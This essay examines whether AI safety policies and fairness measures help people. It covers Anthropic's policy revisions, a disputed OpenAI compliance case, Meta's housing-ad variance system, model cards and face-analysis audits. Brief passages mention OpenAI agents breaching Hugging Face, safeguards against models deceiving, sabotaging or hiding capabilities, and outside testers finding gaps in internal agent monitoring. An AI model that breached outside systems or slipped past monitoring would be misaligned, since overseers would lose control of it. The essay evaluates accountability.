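| February 2026 | Most requirements that depended on a model's abilities became company plans or recommendations to the industry | One company can't make AI safe by itself | Two weeks earlier, it had said that a threshold for AI research was getting harder to rule out |
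| July 2026 | The AI research threshold excludes cases where AI speeds up research but overall progress stays level or slows | The threshold is meant to detect progress that keeps accelerating | METR thinks the models of 15 July, a week later, may have crossed the threshold |

Other revisions made the policy stricter. In April 2026 Anthropic allowed its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, to request outside reviews of risk reports. thezvi points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust did not use this power for the August report. In July Anthropic also committed to disclosing every redaction in its public reports. The same revision, however, reduced the number of employees who must receive the fully unredacted version from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200.

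The February 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* was by far the largest change. Under an earlier edition, the company could deploy a model that had passed a threshold only if it had the required safeguards in place, or interim measures if it couldn't introduce those safeguards immediately. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the company dropped its pledge to pause development if its models' abilities far outstripped safety research.

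Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) still commits it to delay highly capable models in two situations. The first is when Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that catastrophic risks are contained, in which case Anthropic has to match their safety. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell whether either applies. It says it remains free to pause in other cases and would strongly consider doing so.

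Anthropic said it rewrote the policy because its tests couldn't establish whether models had crossed a threshold, governments had done less than it hoped, and a single company might be unable to implement the safeguards for more dangerous models. As an example of the last problem, it cites a report in which the research organisation RAND called the highest standard of security for model weights "currently not possible". Anthropic also argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. It could have kept the old structure and defined the later safeguards so that they were easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat the policy's purpose.

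The employee who led the rewrite defends it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and earlier versions included a warning that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. The employee still accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause. In a comment on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one reader objects that Anthropic's staff had never described the commitments as conditional on what competitors did. thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments.

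Anthropic followed its own procedure for changing the policy, so the rewrite wasn't a breach in the way ignoring the policy would have been. But the critics are right that the old commitment was weaker than it looked, because Anthropic could withdraw it before keeping it became difficult.

### The threshold that Anthropic declared met

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. A company can meet this threshold in either of two ways: its models could replace all its researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly in large part because of automation. Anthropic based its announcement on the second condition.

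A doubling means making two years' normal progress in one. In Anthropic's example, developers normally triple both the computing power they use and the efficiency of their methods each year, for a combined ninefold gain (3 × 3). At double speed, the gain in one year would be 81-fold (9 × 9). The trend must also seem likely to accelerate further.

Under the policy, a doubling counts whether the company observes it or expects it. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic based its decision on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". The day before, Anthropic had published a report on Claude Mythos 5.2 in which it concluded, with some uncertainty, that this model did not meet the threshold. These statements can both be true, since the first is about the company's future progress and the second is about a single model.

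Acting on a forecast is sensible because benchmark results arrive after the research that produced them. Anthropic admitted in an earlier version of the same filing that it had noticed a significant acceleration only after it happened. But outsiders can't check the forecast, because Anthropic didn't disclose which future models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expected, and it redacted forecasts, among other material, from METR's assessment.

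The announcement appeared in a filing for Anthropic's sale of shares, and Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. Companies can face legal claims if they mislead investors, so securities law may have contributed to the disclosure as much as the safety policy did.

The declaration does more to expand what outsiders can check than to restrict what Anthropic may do. Meeting the threshold requires the company to get an outside review of any risk report that covers such models and omits important information from the public version, but it does not require the company to stop developing or releasing models. The reviewer must see a nearly complete version of the report and may publish criticism, including of the redactions. Anthropic also plans to log all its critical AI development work and have AI search the logs for security threats and worrying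 behaviour by staff or models.

Anthropic said it was still "evaluating the implications" of the decision. On 2 December, its policy page listed the July version as the latest, so the company had not announced any change to the rules in the three weeks after it declared the threshold met.

### The allegation against OpenAI

In February 2026, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety framework, and therefore California's SB 53, when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said the model was the company's first to reach the "high" risk category for cybersecurity. The framework requires safeguards to stop such models from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. The Midas Project said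 OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place.

OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with the law. It read the framework as requiring the safeguards only if a model with high cyber risk can also work independently for long periods, and its tests suggested that GPT-5.3-Codex couldn't. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the intended meaning in the safety report released with the model.

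Critics disputed both parts of this answer. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, said the wording didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led benchmarks for completing tasks independently. OpenAI has acknowledged that it has no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relies on indirect ones.

The risk rating, the release and OpenAI's clarification are all documented. Whether OpenAI broke the law depends on what its framework means and on an ability that nobody can yet measure well. The timing of the clarification counts somewhat against OpenAI, because a company that interprets a rule on the day it applies can choose the convenient meaning. Internal records from before the release would be better evidence, and OpenAI's explanation would be much more convincing if they showed that the staff who planned the safety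 testing already read the rule that way.

California's attorney general could investigate, but in February the office would neither confirm nor deny that it was doing so, leaving the allegation and the denial without an official finding. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, noted that SB 53 requires little, since a company may choose its own safety plan and change it as needed, as long as it doesn't violate the plan or lie about it.

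A company may also be able to keep its more ambitious promises outside the law's requirements. Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary and addresses SB 53 in a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which Stelling and colleagues consider less comprehensive. If California treats only the compliance document as the framework that SB 53 requires Anthropic to follow, breaking the voluntary policy would not by itself violate that requirement.

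### Learning or retreat

A company may loosen a rule because it has learned that the rule was unworkable or aimed at the wrong risk, or because following the rule was about to hurt its interests. Both reasons can apply to the same revision. Anthropic's longer testing interval probably allowed better tests, and it also removed a deadline that the company had just missed.

The timing of a change helps show whether it is an honest correction. A company that loosens a rule after a model has crossed the threshold is probably avoiding the consequences, while a change made years earlier is more likely to reflect new knowledge. But developers learn most about a threshold as they approach it, so honest corrections will also tend to come late. A company can also expect to reach a threshold and change the rule just before it applies. Anthropic's claim that it restructured its policy before reaching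 the higher levels is therefore only modest evidence of good faith, especially since it had recently found it hard to rule out that a model had crossed one threshold.

A better test is to apply the old and new versions to the same model. If both require the same safeguards, the revision made no practical difference. If the old version would have blocked a release that the new one allows, the company should have to show that it replaced the lost protection with one at least as good. An outside reviewer with access to internal test results could make this comparison and also check whether staff had criticised the old rule before it became inconvenient for the company.

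Anthropic's July revision shows how difficult the judgment is. The company made its AI research threshold harder to reach shortly before its models may have crossed it, which looks like a weakening of its commitment. But four months later it declared the revised threshold met, which it probably would not have done if it had changed the wording to avoid that result. By then, however, the February rewrite had made the declaration much less burdensome for the company.

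OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach and now wants California to make SB 53 stricter, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. An outsider could test the new rules by checking whether they would have required OpenAI to isolate the agents better or stop them sooner in that breach.

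## Do users benefit, and do findings lead to repairs?

A developer can keep every promise in its safety framework without making anyone better off. To detect this means–ends gap, researchers have to measure what reaches users as well as what the company does. Meta's Variance Reduction System, which changes who sees housing ads on Meta's platforms, is a good test case because it has a numerical target and an outside verifier, and independent researchers have measured some of its effects.

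### A numerical target for housing ads

Advertisers on Meta's platforms choose which users are eligible to see an ad, but Meta's software selects which of them see it. Whenever there is space to show a user an ad, the software holds an auction among the ads aimed at that user. An ad is more likely to win if its bid is higher or if the software predicts that the user will respond. An ad for a flat can therefore go mostly to one racial group even if the landlord wanted to reach everybody.

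In June 2022 the US government sued Meta for housing discrimination, and a court approved a settlement within a week. According to the Justice Department's summary of the case, Meta had to pay $115,054, the highest penalty the Fair Housing Act then allowed. It also had to build a system to reduce racial and other disparities in who saw housing ads. Meta launched the system in January 2023, and the Justice Department said court oversight would last until June 2026.

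The system counts impressions, meaning the number of times an ad appears on someone's screen. As Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, explain, it compares each group's share of an ad's impressions with that group's eligible share. The eligible share is the group's share of all the ad impressions that eligible users received over the previous 30 days. The gap between the two is the ad's variance. For sex, the formula is:

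variance = ½ × (|men's eligible share − men's actual share| + |women's eligible share − women's actual share|)

If men and women each have an eligible share of 50% but men get 60% of the impressions, the variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1, or 10%. Removing it would require moving 10% of the impressions from men to women. While an ad runs, the software raises or lowers the advertiser's bids to bring each group's share of impressions closer to its eligible share. Variance by race works the same way with four groups, and Meta estimates which group users belong to from their surnames and zip codes.

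The settlement doesn't require every ad to stay within a limit. It sets the percentage of housing ads that must do so. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) gives these results for May to August 2024:

| Limit on variance | Ads with at least 300 impressions: target | Result | Ads with over 1,000 impressions: target | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% | 90.2% | 93.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
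| Sex, 5% | 78.3% | 86.3% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Race, 10% | 80.1% | 83.8% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Race, 5% | 56.8% | 64.0% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta met all eight targets. Guidehouse, a consulting firm, confirmed Meta's compliance in each of its five reports between June 2023 and October 2024. Meta proposed the firm and pays it, though the Justice Department had to consent to the choice.

Guidehouse recalculated the percentages from totals that Meta supplied for each ad, and its results matched Meta's exactly. It also tested Meta's method on artificial data. But it had no data on individual users and, according to Imana and colleagues, ran no test ads. Its reports are therefore good evidence that Meta did the calculation correctly and weaker evidence that the totals were accurate.

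### How an ad can meet the target without helping anyone

Even accurate totals wouldn't show that the people who had been missing out now saw more housing ads. Suppose men and women have equal eligible shares for an ad. Each of the changes below brings its variance to zero:

| | Men's impressions | Women's impressions | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any change | 6,000 | 4,000 | 10% |
| Move 1,000 impressions from men to women | 5,000 | 5,000 | 0% |
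| Show the ad less often to men | 4,000 | 4,000 | 0% |
| Show the ad less often to everyone, especially men | 3,000 | 3,000 | 0% |

Women gain only if impressions move to them. The other two changes are forms of levelling down, in which a company reduces a disparity by taking something away from the better-served group. *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (Ebadolahi, 2025) points out that the targets permit this because they don't stop total impressions from falling.

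The targets also count impressions rather than the number of people an ad reaches. Imana and colleagues give the example of an ad shown once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman. The impressions are balanced, but the ad reached 100 times as many men as women.

Another weakness is that an ad with a million impressions counts the same as one with a thousand. For racial variance, Meta may let 19% of the larger ads exceed the 10% limit, and it could choose the biggest ones. Imana and colleagues estimated the effect from about 33,000 political ads, because Meta publishes data on those. The biggest 19% accounted for 79% of all impressions. They don't show that Meta has done this. Separate targets for small and large ads would prevent it.

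The system's targets cover only race and sex, although in its lawsuit the government also alleged discrimination based on disability, religion, national origin and family status.

### What an independent test found

Imana and colleagues tested the system using only tools that any advertiser has. They ran each ad twice and labelled one copy as a housing ad, which they inferred would switch the system on. Meta requires advertisers to label real housing ads, so the researchers instead advertised a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and a financial product. Each copy ran for 24 hours on a budget of $20. They ran 36 pairs, half to measure variance by race and half by sex.

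In the race tests, all 18 ads had a variance above 10% without the system and below 10% with it, including 15 that were below 5% with it. In the tests by sex, 15 of the 18 ads were already below 5% without the system, so it had less to correct.

The result for race is less conclusive than it looks, because outsiders can't see the eligible shares. Imana and colleagues estimated them by averaging the results of the ads that ran with the system on. If those results were similar, they would all be close to the average, even if Meta was aiming at the wrong shares. The test does show that the system made delivery much more uniform.

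With the system that produced this uniformity, ads reached 9.8% fewer people on average for the same budget, and reaching the same number of people cost 12% more.

Without the system, the ad for the hair product went disproportionately to Black users and to women, so white users and men should have seen more of it with the system on. But in four of the six tests, both of the groups being compared saw less of the ad. In another, one group saw much less of it without a matching increase for the other.

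These six tests show that levelling down can happen, but not how often it happens to housing ads, where different groups may be missing out. The two copies of each ad went to separate audiences so that they wouldn't bid against each other, and competition from other advertisers could explain some of the differences.

The experiment therefore leaves open whether more people in disadvantaged groups saw housing ads. But it shows that an ad can meet the settlement's standard while reaching fewer people, so meeting the standard does not guarantee its intended result. Seeing an ad is also only the first step towards renting a flat, and neither Guidehouse nor Imana and colleagues counted applications or leases.

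### Where Meta had no binding target

The legal target seems to have changed what the software did. Meta voluntarily extended the system to ads for jobs and credit, which the settlement doesn't cover. Imana and colleagues also ran the hair-product ad under the job and credit labels and measured what share of its delivery went to Black users.

| Label on the ad | Share delivered to Black users | Variance by race |
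|---|---|---|
| None | 60–65% | Above 10% |
| Job or credit (voluntary) | 55–60% | Above 10% |
| Housing (binding target) | 43–44% | Below 10% |

The comparison is informative because the ad and the company were the same, and Meta says it uses the same framework for housing, jobs and credit. The most obvious difference is that a court could hold Meta to a numerical target only for housing. However, the comparison covers just one ad and three audiences, and Meta may have had other reasons for allowing more variance in jobs and credit.

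### Whether fairer delivery has to cost more

Imana and colleagues also tried a simpler method, dividing the $20 budget equally among four campaigns, one each for Black men, Black women, white men and white women. In most comparisons, this reached more people in every group than Meta's system did for the same money. Meta's system therefore costs more because of its design, and fairer delivery doesn't always require that extra cost.

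Most landlords couldn't copy the method, because the settlement bars Meta from offering housing advertisers targeting options that relate to race, sex or other protected characteristics. Meta would have to divide their advertising budgets for them.

Corpus and Koenecke (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, tested a version of budget splitting in a real Google Ads campaign. A state agency wanted its ads about help for small businesses to reach men and women equally, but Google had been showing the ads more often to users it had labelled as male. The researchers divided the budget by gender. They also set out to include people whose gender Google couldn't infer, who may be more likely to be poor or non-binary. Targeting only labelled men and women would have excluded them.

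The result was a compromise. Ad delivery was more even than when the agency ignored gender, and the ads cost less than they would have with more detailed targeting. An agency that reported only the balance between people labelled as men and women could have improved its figure by excluding everyone else.

### What readers do with model cards

Documentation affects users less directly than an ad system does. A model card can help them only if someone reads it and then chooses a better model or uses the same one more carefully.

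Many model cards give readers little to act on. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) analysed 32,111 cards on Hugging Face as of October 2022 and found that about 74% had a section on training, but only 17% had one on limitations. In a more recent sample of 100 cards, *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found that more than 90 covered the model's architecture and evaluation metrics, while only about 60 mentioned unsuitable uses.

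Liang and colleagues also tested whether adding detailed model cards changed downloads. They chose 42 popular models that had no card or one of at most 100 words. One of the researchers, a Hugging Face employee, wrote new cards for them, which averaged about 600 words and took 40 minutes each. The team compared these models' weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after the cards were added with those of 92 similar models whose cards they left unchanged.

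| Group | Models | Change in weekly downloads (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| First batch of new cards | 26 | +2.2% (−1.5% to +5.9%) |
| Second batch, a week later | 16 | +29.0% (+10.6% to +47.5%) |
| Models without new cards, compared with the first batch | 92 | +2.4% (+0.5% to +4.4%) |

The new cards made no detectable difference in the first batch and apparently a large one in the second. Liang and colleagues suggest that Thanksgiving may have hidden an effect in the first batch. This explanation is not very convincing, because Thanksgiving (24 November 2022) fell within three weeks of both uploads and would also have affected the comparison group. The second batch had only 16 models, so a few that became popular for other reasons could have produced much of the increase.

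A larger experiment could settle whether cards increase downloads, but downloads are a poor measure of benefit. If a card warns that a model translates medical terms badly, and hospitals stop downloading the model as a result, the card has helped them while reducing downloads. A card that merely makes a weak model look professional could increase downloads without helping users.

A better test would ask engineers to choose a model for a particular job, where one of the candidates has a serious flaw for that job. Half the engineers would get detailed cards that disclose the flaw, and half would get short cards that don't. If the detailed cards help, the engineers who receive them should pick the flawed model less often than the others do.

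### Using a dashboard and making better decisions

A company can count how often its staff open a monitoring dashboard, but frequent use doesn't show that they make better decisions. In an invented example, reviewers check 1,000 chatbot answers, of which 50 are wrong:

| | Wrong answers caught | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Without the dashboard | 20 of 50 | 10 of 950 |
| With the dashboard | 30 of 50 | 100 of 950 |

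The dashboard helps reviewers catch ten more errors but also leads them to reject 90 more correct answers. That trade-off may be worthwhile for a chatbot that gives advice on drug doses, but probably not for one that recommends films. A survey of whether the reviewers liked the dashboard would not show this trade-off.

Dashboards that show a model's error rates for different groups need a similar test of whether engineers who have them release fairer models than engineers who don't. An engineer may notice that a model makes more mistakes about women and still release it, because the dashboard doesn't show how large a difference is acceptable or how to reduce it.

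In Anthropic's test of permission prompts, most testers approved a dangerous command that was on their screens, so displaying the command was not enough to make them catch it. To isolate the effect of a dashboard, researchers could plant faults in the same way, randomly assign reviewers to work with or without the dashboard, and count missed faults and false alarms.

### Face analysis companies after a public audit

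The best-known evidence that published findings lead to repairs comes from audits of software that guesses people's gender from photographs of their faces. In 2018, the Gender Shades audit reported that products from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Face++ made far more mistakes about darker-skinned women than about lighter-skinned men. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) retested the three companies' products and added products from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit hadn't named.

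| | Error for darker-skinned women | Overall error |
|---|---|---|
| IBM, Microsoft and Face++ (named in the first audit) | Fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points | Fell by 5.7 to 8.3 percentage points |
| Amazon (not named) | 31.4% at the second audit | 8.7% at the second audit |
| Kairos (not named) | 22.5% at the second audit | 6.6% at the second audit |

Raji and Buolamwini report that all three named companies released new versions within seven months. The improvement was large and fast, and it was greatest for the group the audit had highlighted, which suggests that public criticism had an effect. The two unnamed companies' products also performed significantly worse than those of the named companies in the second audit.

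However, that comparison lacks earlier figures for Amazon and Kairos. If Amazon's error rate for darker-skinned women had been 51% at the time of the first audit, it would have fallen by 20 points without Amazon being publicly named, about as much as the rates at some of the named companies. The three companies named in the first audit also weren't chosen at random, so they may have had more staff working on the problem or customers who cared more about it.

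The second audit used the same photographs as the first. This makes the results comparable over time, but it also allowed companies to improve on photographs of that type without improving as much on the blurred or badly lit pictures that customers might submit. Photographs the companies had never seen would have been a stronger test of the repair.

Raji and Buolamwini (2023) were cautious about audits in general in *Actionable Auditing Revisited*, writing that "we struggle to understand the real-world impact of these audits". Lower error rates do improve the product, but their benefit to the people in the photographs depends on who uses the software and for what.

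### Repairs after outsiders tested internal monitoring

A more recent case concerns software that the public never uses. In October 2026 METR reported that outside testers had found gaps in the system OpenAI was using in July to monitor AI agents inside the company. OpenAI reported the same month, in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), that it had extended the monitoring since July to more of its work with its most capable models.

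Outsiders got deep access and found a weakness, and OpenAI responded within months, which is what supporters of stronger audits hope for. The law didn't require OpenAI to accept the testers' findings. But the audit may not have been the only cause of the response. OpenAI's agents had breached Hugging Face in July, which gave the company a strong reason to improve its monitoring even without outside testing.

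Wider coverage also doesn't necessarily improve detection, because the number of agents monitored only measures activity. A company could monitor twice as many agents and still miss the same types of misbehaviour, or produce so many alerts that staff stop reading them carefully.

METR (2026) reports that Anthropic allowed a similar exercise, in which a METR staff member spent three weeks testing part of the company's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since repaired. For both companies, the most direct check would be for outside testers to return, repeat the attempts that succeeded and try new ones. If the old attempts failed but new ones succeeded, the company would have fixed the reported examples but not the underlying weakness.
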